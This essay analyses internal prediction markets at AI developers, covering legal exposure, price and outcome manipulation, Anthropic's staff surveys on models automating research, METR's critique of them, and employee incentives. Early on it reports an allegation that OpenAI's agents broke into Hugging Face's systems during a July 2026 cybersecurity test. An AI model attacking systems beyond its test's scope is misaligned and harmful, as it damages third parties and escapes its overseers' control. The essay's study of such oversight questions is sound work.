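An internal market records what employees believed and when. AI developers have had reason to think about such records since autumn 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents, reportedly including some on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

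In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test that July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

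A market price could be important evidence in a case like this. Each side in an American lawsuit can generally demand any relevant document that isn't privileged, and agencies such as the FTC can demand documents before they sue. Privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Prices that managers use to plan releases wouldn't be privileged just because the company's lawyers also received them. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant records, and a court can penalise it for deleting them.

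Suppose a developer had asked its staff to bet on whether its agents would break into another company's systems during testing, and the price had stood at 12% for two months before they did. A plaintiff would argue that the developer had been warned. The developer could answer that its staff had thought an attack unlikely, but that might not be enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the attack did $100 million of damage, a 12% chance of it is an expected loss of $12 million. A developer that had refused to spend $3 million on a safeguard that would have prevented the attack would look careless.

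The record could also help the company. At a price of 1%, the expected loss would have been only $1 million, so not spending $3 million would look reasonable. A company that had seen the price rise and delayed its tests could show that it took the warning seriously. Without a market, the plaintiff could still demand worried employees' emails and chat messages, which might sound more alarming than a market price.

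Even an accurate market could look damning in hindsight. If a company's market covers 40 possible incidents and correctly gives each a 5% chance, the company should expect two of them to happen. A jury would hear a great deal about those two and perhaps nothing about the other 38. The FTC, which can act against deceptive practices, might also compare the market's prices with the company's public statements. If a company told customers that a model was safe while its own staff put the chance of a serious incident at 15%, it would have to explain the difference.

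Lawyers may therefore advise against opening a market on incidents, or want to close one when its price begins to rise. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suspected that executives at other companies had shut down their markets partly because they feared legal trouble. Traders also have reason to worry, because records that link names to bets could show who expected the incident and what they did about it.

A developer wouldn't avoid these risks by using a survey instead, because a plaintiff can demand the average of 50 employees' written estimates as easily as a market price. But a survey only records what staff thought on the day they answered. The records of a market that is always open could show that the price tripled two days before the company released the model, and which executives had looked at the price in between.

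## Manipulating the price and manipulating the outcome

If a market price can delay a release or be used in a lawsuit, some employees may want to change it. Price manipulation means trading against one's own belief to influence the people who read the price. For example, a manager might buy contracts on an on-time launch, expecting to lose points, so that executives keep funding the project. Outcome manipulation means changing the event itself to win a bet. For example, an engineer who has bet that the launch will be late might work more slowly. The manager's trades make the forecast wrong, while the engineer's forecast may be accurate because she helped cause the delay.

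### Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in a 2006 laboratory experiment, summarised in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011). Participants traded an asset that was worth one of three amounts. Half of them knew one of the two wrong amounts and half knew the other, so they could identify the right amount only by pooling their information. Without manipulators, the price reached the right amount. The experimenters then paid some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted the price to go and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

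Oprea, Porter and colleagues, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who watched the prices and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Some traders earned a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed a particular value. These traders tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

The manipulators in both experiments had fairly weak incentives, because they paid for losing trades out of their own earnings and each would have preferred to leave the manipulation to the others. Deck and colleagues therefore tested a much stronger manipulator. Eight traders each received a clue about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each clue had a two-thirds chance of being right. If six clues pointed to 100 and two to 0, the odds were 16 to 1 that the asset was worth 100, so the ideal price was 94. In two sessions without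 a manipulator, average prices followed the ideal price fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.59.

In a third session, one manipulator at a time knew the true value and had a third of the cash in the market. Manipulators earned money only when forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong value. The correlation fell to 0.02. The average price stayed between 46 and 72 in all 20 rounds, including four in which, unknown to the traders, no manipulator was active.

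Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulator, and they ran only one session of each kind, so the result may partly reflect which eight people happened to be trading. They also found that unaccepted offers still contained useful information, but a company that uses a market maker usually has no such list of offers.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson argues that manipulators can be useful because they lose money to anyone who knows the truth. If traders expect a manipulator, they bet more, and more of them research the facts. Hanson and Oprea (2009) derive this in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* by adapting a model of financial markets in the style of the economist Albert Kyle.

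A simple version of Kyle's model shows the mechanism. Suppose a contract pays one point for each day that a launch is late. Before anyone trades, the delay has a standard deviation, *s*, of 20 days. Some people trade for reasons unrelated to the facts, and their net purchases have a standard deviation, *z*, of 10 contracts. If *n* traders have found out the true delay and each bets as much as is profitable, then

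profit of each informed trader = s · z / (√n · (n + 1))

typical error left in the price = s / √(n + 1)

Suppose that finding out the delay takes work worth 45 points. Two traders will do it, since each makes about 47 points, but with a third, each would make only 29. The price is then typically wrong by 11.5 days. Now a manipulator joins, and nobody knows how far he wants to push the price or in which direction. If his trades double *z* to 20, three traders will do the work, making 58 points each, and the typical error falls to 10 days. The second formula doesn't contain *z* because informed traders respond to the extra noise by betting more.

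A manipulator can still succeed on a particular day. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that any purchase raises the price if everyone else's trades stay the same. He claims that the price becomes more accurate on average, across everything a manipulator might want.

This requires other traders to expect manipulation and be able to find out the truth. They also need enough money, individually or together, to take the other side. Hanson expects the benefit in real-money markets "if most anyone can play".

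In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), he adds the condition that the errors must not be largest when they do the most harm. Terrorists might distort a market on attacks most strongly before their biggest attacks. The average error could then fall while the market missed the attacks that mattered most. Similarly, managers at an AI developer might work hardest to hide doubts about the model that most of its revenue depends on.

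### Random bets in 817 public markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how quickly traders undo a manipulator's bets outside the laboratory. They used Manifold, a public website where people bet play money that they could convert into donations to charity. After excluding markets where moving the price by 5 percentage points would cost more than about $2, they randomly assigned 817 yes/no markets to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. They raised the price by 5 points in the first group, lowered it by 5 points in the second and left the third alone.

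| Time after the bets | Gap between the raised and lowered groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders had undone only a quarter of the change after a week, and less than half after two months. Prices recovered by 33% in a week in markets with an above-median number of traders, and by 17% in the rest. They recovered by 47% where another forecasting site, Metaculus, had the same question, and by 23% elsewhere. Either difference could be due to chance, but Rasooly and Rozzi's theory predicts both.

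They repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. Moving the price by 4 points cost an average of about $16. The gap narrowed over the following week but didn't close.

Traders may leave a false price alone because they think somebody else knows something. Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market with 11 traders who never changed their beliefs. Even then, the price went only about 40% of the way back, because each trader had limited money and disliked risk. When the simulated traders adopted the market price as their own belief, the price didn't recover at all.

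These results contradict the common view, based partly on failed attempts to manipulate election markets, that traders quickly reverse such bets. They don't refute Hanson and Oprea's argument, which concerns traders who expect a manipulator. The loss of accuracy was small. Moving a well-calibrated price by 5 points adds only 0.0025 (0.05²) to its squared error on average. But a manager could draw a very different conclusion if those 5 points took the price of a serious incident from 6% to 1%.

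Rasooly and Rozzi think a much larger push might look suspicious and fade faster. They also made only one bet in each market, whereas a determined manipulator could keep betting.

### A dozen traders who know what the boss wants

A company market may have too few traders to correct a manipulated price. Suppose 12 employees are trading on whether a model will ship by 30 June. The company uses Hanson's market maker with b = 100 and limits each person's stake to 20 points. The price is 30%, which is about right. Three managers who want to please the chief executive each put 20 points on Yes, and the price rises to 62%. It takes 72 points to bring it back to 30%, so at least four of the other nine employees would have to recognize that the price is too high and bet against the managers.

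The limit on stakes also prevents the mechanism in Kyle's model from working. If the two informed traders can't bet more than before and nobody else may join, a manipulator who doubles *z* raises the typical error from 11.5 days to about 16, even if the price is adjusted as well as possible for the extra noise.

Knowing what the chief executive wants may not help traders correct the price. Traders in the 2006 experiment could correct for the manipulators' known preference because they had no reason to share it. In a company, all 12 traders may want to please the chief executive, leaving nobody to make the correction. This may explain some of the optimism in Google's prices.

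Another difficulty, which a commenter on Overcoming Bias raised, is that an insider's trades look just like a manipulator's. If only one engineer knows about a fault, colleagues who suspect her of manipulation may bet against her and push the price back to where it was. Hanson's response is that the price improves on average, but that is little help to a company with one important question and one person who knows the answer.

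Executives who try to correct the price for manipulation themselves, for instance by reading 62% as 45%, may rely on it too little. In an experiment, *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) found that people acting as managers made too little use of prices when there were manipulators in the market. Suspecting manipulation led them to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating. A company could reduce suspicion by barring executives and the project's managers from trading, but the price would then no longer reflect what only they know, such as a plan to move more engineers onto the project.

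### Employees who can change the result

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model employees who bet on an event and can also affect it. The employees start with different opinions and have some private evidence. Each can make an effort to bring the event about or prevent it, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The model adds everything up in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

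log-odds = the employee's initial opinion + everyone's evidence + everyone's effort

Effort to prevent the event counts as negative. Employees work towards whichever outcome they have bet on. Part of the opposing effort cancels out and is wasted, but usually some is left over.

Suppose two equally cautious employees bet on whether an AI model will cause a serious incident. One thinks the chance is 10% and the other thinks it is 2%. In the economic model, the price settles at about 4.5%, and each person's effort depends on the gap between their belief and the price. The gaps are 5.5 and 2.5 points, so the employee who bet on the incident tries harder to cause it than the other does to prevent it. She also expects her effort to achieve more, because doubling the odds raises a 10% chance to 18%, while halving them reduces a 2% chance only to 1%. With two such traders, a market on an unlikely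 incident would therefore make the incident somewhat more likely. The same holds for any event priced below 50%, though the net effort never takes the price above 50%.

The model leaves out salaries, reputations and consciences, which give most employees strong reasons to prevent an incident. But it also assumes that causing an event is as easy as preventing it. Strumpf points out in *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* that employees can bring about a bad outcome for the company far more easily than a good one.

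Employees may also cooperate. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, study two people who trade one after the other and then decide the result between them, as two engineers might if their work determined whether a task was finished on time. If the second engineer is unlikely to trade, the price reflects what the first expects to happen. If the second will probably trade, the two can collude without discussing it. With Hanson's market maker, the first might move the price from 50% to 80%, leaving some profit for the second, who moves it to 100%. Both then finish on time and collect their winnings. If the first had gone beyond 80%, the second would have earned more by betting against her and finishing late. The final forecast is perfect, but managers learn little from it about what the engineers knew beforehand. The engineers could also move the price to 20% and then zero, and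 both finish late.

Real cases of sabotage to win a bet are hard to find. In his chapter for Hahn and Tetlock, Hanson wrote that he knew of nobody who had used financial markets to profit from sabotage. The closest case was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002 he set off destructive code on a thousand company computers after investing $20,000 in options that would pay if PaineWebber's share price fell. He caused $3 million of damage, but the share price didn't fall and he was soon caught. An engineer who put off a repair to win a bet would be much harder to catch.

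### An engineer who has bet on an incident

Suppose an AI developer runs a market on whether its new model will cause a serious incident within three months. The price is 5%, and the market maker again has b = 100. An engineer finds a fault that nobody else knows about. She thinks the chance of an incident is 30% if the fault remains and 5% if she fixes it.

She buys Yes contracts until the price reaches 30%, which takes 210 contracts and 30.5 points. The bet is honest as long as the fault remains, and managers can see from the price that something is wrong, but she now has a reason not to fix the fault.

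| What she does | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the fault without betting | 0 | 0 |
| Bets, then fixes the fault | 10.5 | −20.0 |
| Bets, then leaves the fault | 62.9 | 32.4 |

Once she has bet, she loses about 52 points if she fixes the fault. She could keep them just by working on something else first.

Betting the other way would give her a reason to fix the fault. If her colleagues already knew about the fault and the price was 30%, she could buy No contracts until the price fell to 5%, and then fix the fault. She would expect to make 20 points. The company would be paying her for a useful repair, but an unscrupulous engineer might introduce faults to profit from repairing them.

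### What the remedies cost in information

The simplest remedy is to keep the stakes small. If a point is worth one cent, the engineer gains 52 cents by leaving the fault, and hardly anyone would risk an incident for that. At $10 a point, she gains more than $500. But small stakes also give employees less reason to look for faults or to bet on what they find.

Position limits restrict how much an employee can gain from a bad outcome. In one of Hanson's examples, finishing a project on time is worth at least $200 to an employee's professional reputation, and the company thinks a $100 incentive to finish on time would be enough to stop him from sabotaging it. The company could let him buy a contract that pays $100 if the project is late, because he would still be at least $100 better off if it finished on time.

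It is hard to estimate what a good outcome is worth to each person, and to stop people from evading the limit through a friend's account. The limit also weakens the warning. If the engineer could hold only 100 contracts, her gain from leaving the fault unfixed would fall from 52 points to 25, but she could raise the price only from 5% to about 12.5%. Managers would see that the risk had more than doubled, when she believed it was six times as high.

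A company could instead exclude everyone who can affect the result. The price would then stay at 5%, because the only person who knew about the fault couldn't trade. Hanson calls limiting participation a "crude" strategy. Excluding only some people would lose less information. A tester who reports faults but doesn't repair them could still trade, while the people who rule on whether an incident was "serious" should stay out, since they can decide who wins. This has some support from Chakraborty and Das's model, in which the price remains informative when some of those who decide the result are unlikely to trade.

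Barring bets on failure would remove the engineer's reason to leave the fault, but it would also prevent worried staff from betting on their view. Suppose a contract on an incident opens at 10%. Ten traders think the true chance is 15% and two think it is 3%. If they can bet only against an incident, the ten have no reason to bet, and the two push the price down to 3%, so the price reflects only the most optimistic opinion among the staff.

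Hanson suggests softening this for employees who have little to lose from a failure by giving them a bonus that depends on success and letting them sell it. The engineer might start with 210 contracts that each pay one point if there is no incident. If she can't get the fault fixed, she can sell them all for 179 points, which raises the price of an incident from 5% to 30%. She no longer holds any contracts, so she loses nothing if someone repairs the fault later. If she can fix it herself, she does better to keep the contracts, which are worth about 199 points to her once the fault is gone, and the price rightly stays at 5%.

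Under this scheme, an employee who has sold everything can't express further alarm. Employees who keep their contracts also have a reason to hide incidents, so the company would need someone without a stake to look for incidents and rule on them.

Hanson also proposes that, after a suspicious event, investigators be allowed to see who made which trades. This could deter the engineer from leaving the fault in place. But an innocent colleague who had correctly predicted the incident would also come under suspicion, and employees who foresaw that might not bet at all.

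## Anthropic's staff surveys on model capability

Anthropic surveys its staff on whether a new model could do the job of a junior researcher at the company. It could put the same question to an internal market, but staff who answer a survey don't win or lose money or points depending on whether they are right. In February 2026, a survey of 16 employees was the company's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to automating AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found this evidence inadequate.

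Anthropic surveys its staff on model capability because a model that could do AI research might speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess the risks in time. In 2025 its safety policy set a capability threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only researcher". If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing goals its developers never intended, and explain how the company had reduced them.

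### Five surveys in a year

The first survey appeared in Anthropic's May 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Four researchers each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes, and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic asked them whether it could "completely automate a junior ML researcher", and all four said no.

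| Model | People asked | How Anthropic chose them | Answers | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | A few technical staff | None thought it could replace a junior researcher | Supported automated tests, most of which pointed the same way |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 7 | A few technical staff | None thought so | Used together with a set of automated tests |
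| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | Mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code | None thought so, but two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Greater, because the model had reached most of the automated limits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | A wider mix, including infrastructure and maintenance staff | 11 said unlikely within three months, 3 likely, 2 already possible | Main evidence |
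| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | Not stated | 1 said already possible, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | Less than the company's daily experience of the model |

A unanimous answer from four people is weak evidence. If 30% of Anthropic's researchers had thought that Opus 4 could replace a junior colleague, four chosen at random would still all have said no about a quarter of the time.

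In all three of its 2025 surveys, Anthropic's rule was to treat the threshold as not reached if fewer than half of the respondents thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below a factor of three. Eight of the 18 people who tested Opus 4.5 could have said yes and the first condition would still have been met, although Anthropic also took their comments into account.

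Six of the seven researchers surveyed about Sonnet 4.5 estimated their productivity gains, which ranged from 15% to about 100%. Anthropic reported that four of the seven attributed most of the gain to Claude Code and not to the new model. The median estimate was 100% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the mean fell from 220% to 152%. Anthropic had also changed the mix of people surveyed, so the lower mean doesn't show that the newer model was less useful. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic explained that its heaviest users might do work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well.

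The question also changed between 2025, when Anthropic asked whether the model could replace a junior researcher, and 2026, when it added a question about whether three months of further work on the surrounding software would make this possible. The later question is more like a forecast, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in worried answers reflects better models. Anthropic also didn't run a survey for every model. Its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model released in the same month as Opus 4.6, has no survey section.

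Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's capability mainly from its own daily use of the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, talked to employees, watched how research was going and concluded that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic conceded that it is "inherently difficult" to show the basis for such a judgement to outsiders, who could at least count the answers to a survey.

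In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. This would probably have broken the 2025 rule, which required a median below three. By then Anthropic's threshold was instead whether a model could replace all its researchers and research engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic argued that research also depends on computing power, and that individual productivity would have to rise about ten times as much to double the pace. This may well be right, but Anthropic can't check it by asking staff to estimate their own productivity.

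Anthropic has reached similar conclusions about newer models. In July 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers, and it later described Mythos 5.1 as well below their level. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low that month, but with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

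### The 16 answers on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests were too easy to be informative. Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the limit on most tasks in one set of AI research tests. On another set it scored 0.61, and Anthropic could have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold only if the score had been below 0.6.

In its risk report that month, Anthropic therefore relied heavily on the staff survey. The company had asked staff whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months. Engineers could use that time to improve the model's tools and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through long tasks. Eleven people thought the model was unlikely to reach that level in time, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job.

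Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. Some, for example, thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to the risk report, none of the 16 thought the model had reached the threshold.

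Anthropic had good reason to question inconsistent answers, but it questioned only people whose answers implied more risk. If two of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Such follow-ups can lower the number of worried answers but not raise it. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it again suspected the numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it left the numbers unchanged.

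### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the survey worked. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of its conversations with the five employees. It also shared an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but allowed METR to publish without redactions.

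METR's most serious concern about the survey was the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to pick the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. All 16 respondents could have picked it while believing the model had a nearly even chance of being able to do the job by May.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and staff read in the first line that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level "out or in". The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor issue, along with the follow-up conversations, in which employees might have felt more pressure than in a survey. METR had no reason to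 think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only the summaries.

Even honest employees could have been wrong. METR doubts that people can judge how AI affects their work, partly because of its own experiments. In one of its trials in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with a model could tell how much it might improve with better tools.

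METR also thought the survey question was too narrow. A model could greatly accelerate AI progress without replacing every researcher, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction of the research.

Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees it contacted had never directly answered the key question, but "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had still counted this person among those who thought the model was below the threshold. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the summary of its original review. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

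METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, a word the risk report had left out. METR updated its review on the assumption that Anthropic would make both changes.

Both versions reached the same conclusion. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested the model wasn't capable enough, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. By the time METR finished in late April, most of the three months in the survey question had passed, so it could partly rely on what had happened.

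METR recommended that future surveys include more respondents, use neutral wording and describe how long each person had used the model. It also suggested adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting staff give any percentage. But outside reviewers may not see the next survey. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

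### How a market would differ

| | Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 | An internal prediction market |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose 16 people, and each answer counted equally | Staff decide whether to trade, and those who bet more have more influence |
| Anonymity towards the company | Anthropic knew who had given which answer | Traders can use ID numbers, but whoever runs the software may be able to identify them |
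| Follow-up questions | Anthropic contacted the five most worried respondents | None are needed, since anyone who disagrees with the price can bet against it |
| Reward for accuracy | None mentioned | Points, prizes or status |
| Later scoring | None published | Part of the resolution of every contract |
| Room for reasons | Staff described what the model did badly | A trade has no explanation attached, though traders can post comments |

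A market would have solved the problem with the 50% answer, because traders could have pushed the price down to 2% or left it at 40%. It would also have made worried staff harder to override. Anthropic could change the survey's result by talking to five worried employees, but in a market, a manager who thought they were wrong would have had to bet against them and could have lost.

But 16 people would make a very thin market, and a few confident traders could have set the price. Traders would also have seen each other's bets, whereas survey respondents can answer without knowing what their colleagues think. This independence is valuable if, as at Google, people who sit together tend to make the same bets.

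A survey is better than a prediction market at collecting reasons, which a price such as 12% does not show. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. Some thought that it had enough "raw power" for the job and that it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some help. Engineers can use these comments to decide what to fix or test next.

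Follow-up questions can also uncover misunderstandings, provided the company asks everyone. If five of 16 traders had misread a contract, their bets would have distorted the price, and the company might never have learned why.

Surveys also work better when the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Traders would have to bet on what their managers will decide, whereas an employee answering a survey can give her own opinion. She may still have reasons to withhold it, especially if the survey isn't anonymous.

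### A survey question that could be scored

Anthropic couldn't easily score the answers to its question about Opus 4.6. "Unlikely" covers everything from 0% to almost 50%, and the survey didn't define a test that would show whether the model had become a drop-in replacement. It could have asked for a forecast instead:

"By 31 May 2026, will Claude Opus 4.6 complete at least 8 of 10 test assignments to the standard we expect of an L4 researcher? Give any probability from 0% to 100%."

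To settle the question, Anthropic could randomly pick ten week-long assignments that its L4 researchers had recently finished. The model would get the same instructions as the researchers and could use any tools the company had built by then. Three senior researchers who had made no forecast would grade the work without knowing whether a person or the model had done it. If Anthropic never ran the test, no forecasts would count.

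The same split of opinion could then produce very different averages. Suppose the two most impressed employees said 90%, the next three said 60% and the other eleven said 3%. The average would be 25%. If those eleven had instead said 40%, the average would be 50%, and a careful company would start preparing stronger safeguards. Anthropic's actual survey would have recorded 11, 3 and 2 in both cases.

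If the model failed the test, someone who had said 3% would have a squared error of about 0.001, compared with 0.36 for 60% and 0.81 for 90%. One result is little evidence of who forecasts well. But Anthropic surveyed staff about five models in a year, and if it had also asked for a separate forecast on each of ten assignments, it would have had 50 results. Results for the same model would tend to be correlated, so together they would provide less evidence than 50 independent ones. Anthropic could still have used them to check whether heavy users of Claude Code, for example, were consistently too optimistic about what a model could do.

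The new question is also narrower. A model might complete eight of the ten assignments and still do a colleague's job badly, because it couldn't follow the company's priorities or identify which projects were worth doing. Running the test would take time, and the assignments might become too easy within a year, as Anthropic's earlier tests did. The company should therefore keep asking staff for opinions and reasons alongside the forecast. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that outsiders draft the survey they would like developers to give their staff. This could also help avoid the leading wording that METR criticised.

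### Checking what staff had said

Anthropic came closest to checking its staff's judgement when it assessed Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed the model had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan written by a person. Anthropic admitted that it had looked only at positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated.

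These claims were about past work and didn't include probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated. But they suggest that early enthusiasm for a model can be misleading, which is a good reason to record forecasts and check them later.

Anthropic designed its surveys for safety decisions, but the results it published for these five models don't include scores for staff forecasts. Google does score the forecasters in its market, which is general-purpose and wasn't designed for safety decisions. A developer could run a safety market or score its staff's forecasts without telling anyone, so outsiders can't assume that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Anthropic has never tried either.

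Anthropic could start with the answers it already has. The three-month periods in its questions about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ended months ago, and it knows who gave at least some of the worried answers. If it decided whether either model had become a drop-in replacement within those three months, it could compare those employees' later forecasts with their colleagues'.

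## Whether honest trading pays an employee

Anthropic mentioned no reward for being right in its surveys. A market would offer one, but an employee who doubts that a model is safe would have to weigh her possible winnings against the harm an honest bet might do to her career and the value of her shares.

### What an honest bet is worth

Suppose a developer opens a contract on whether its new model will meet the company's safety conditions by 30 June. The price is 50%, and a tester thinks the true chance is 20%. Compared with staying out of the market, an honest bet gives her

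expected payoff = T − q · K + s · E

T is the employee's expected trading profit. The chance that managers work out who made the trade is q, and K is the harm to her career if they do. Her trade may also persuade executives to delay the model. It raises the chance of a delay by s, and a delay changes the value of her shares by E, which can be positive or negative.

The figures below are illustrative unless credited to a source. If the market maker has b = 100 and a point is worth $1, T is about $19. Suppose she has only a 1% chance of being discovered, but discovery would cost her $500,000 in lost pay and promotions. Her expected cost is $5,000, so, leaving her shares aside, she does much better to say nothing.

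The company could offer her more by raising b, since her profit grows in proportion to it. Raising her profit from $19 to $5,000 would take a b of about $26,000, and the company could then lose up to b · ln 2, or about $18,000, on a single question. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests subsidising important markets to learn what insiders at AI companies know. A large developer could afford this. A hundred such questions a year would cost at most $1.8 million, and Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

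But the tester would have to stake about $24,000, with a one-in-five chance of losing it all. Few employees would do that with their own savings, so the company would have to provide the stakes. The subsidy also pays traders only for moving the price. If two testers with the same belief each move it part of the way from 50% to 20%, they share the $5,000, but each takes the full 1% risk. The company would have to double b to compensate both. With stakes this high, an engineer could also make thousands of dollars by leaving a fault in place.

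The career cost may be more than half a million dollars. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion when the company went public in November 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though the typical employee probably has much less. For an employee who would forfeit $5 million in shares if dismissed, a 1% chance of dismissal is an expected loss of $50,000.

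### Hiding the trader is cheaper than paying her

The table shows how the necessary subsidy depends on the chance of identification, if discovery costs the tester $500,000.

| Chance that managers identify her | Expected career cost | b needed to offset it | Most the company could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50,000 | $259,000 | $180,000 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $26,000 | $18,000 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $2,600 | $1,800 |
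| 0.01% | $50 | $260 | $180 |

If 100 questions a year resembled this one, the company would expect to pay traders $500,000 at a 1% risk of identification and $50,000 at 0.1%. Hiding traders' identities well enough to cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% would therefore save money if it cost less than $450,000 a year.

With b = 100, however, $19 would make up for the risk of being identified only if that risk were below 1 in 26,000. No company could credibly promise that, so a market with small prizes has to rely on employees who also want to prevent harm. Some clearly do. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

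Someone willing to give up $2 million to warn their managers will probably speak up without a market. A market could add the views of colleagues who would give up $1,000 but not $2 million. They would trade if their chance of being identified were below about 0.2%, even for a prize of $19.

### Shares can favour silence or a warning

Suppose the tester owns $5 million of shares, and a three-month delay would lower the share price by 2%, costing her $100,000. The delay would also give engineers time to repair a fault, reducing the chance of a serious incident from 30% to 5%. If an incident would cut the share price by 20%, the repair is worth 5% of her holding (0.25 × 0.20), or $250,000. Her expected net gain from a delay is therefore $150,000, and a trade that makes a delay one percentage point more likely adds $1,500 to her expected payoff.

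If an incident would cut the share price by only 5%, however, the repair would be worth $62,500 to her, less than the delay would cost her. Her trade would then reduce the value of her shares by $375 on average. Her shares therefore give her a financial reason to warn the company about dangers that would hurt investors, but not about harm to other people that would barely affect the share price.

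An employee's incentives also depend on when she can sell her shares. Dina reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee who plans to sell soon after a launch gains if the launch is on time, and she may have sold before anything goes wrong. Someone who has to hold her shares for another year has more reason to worry about an incident.

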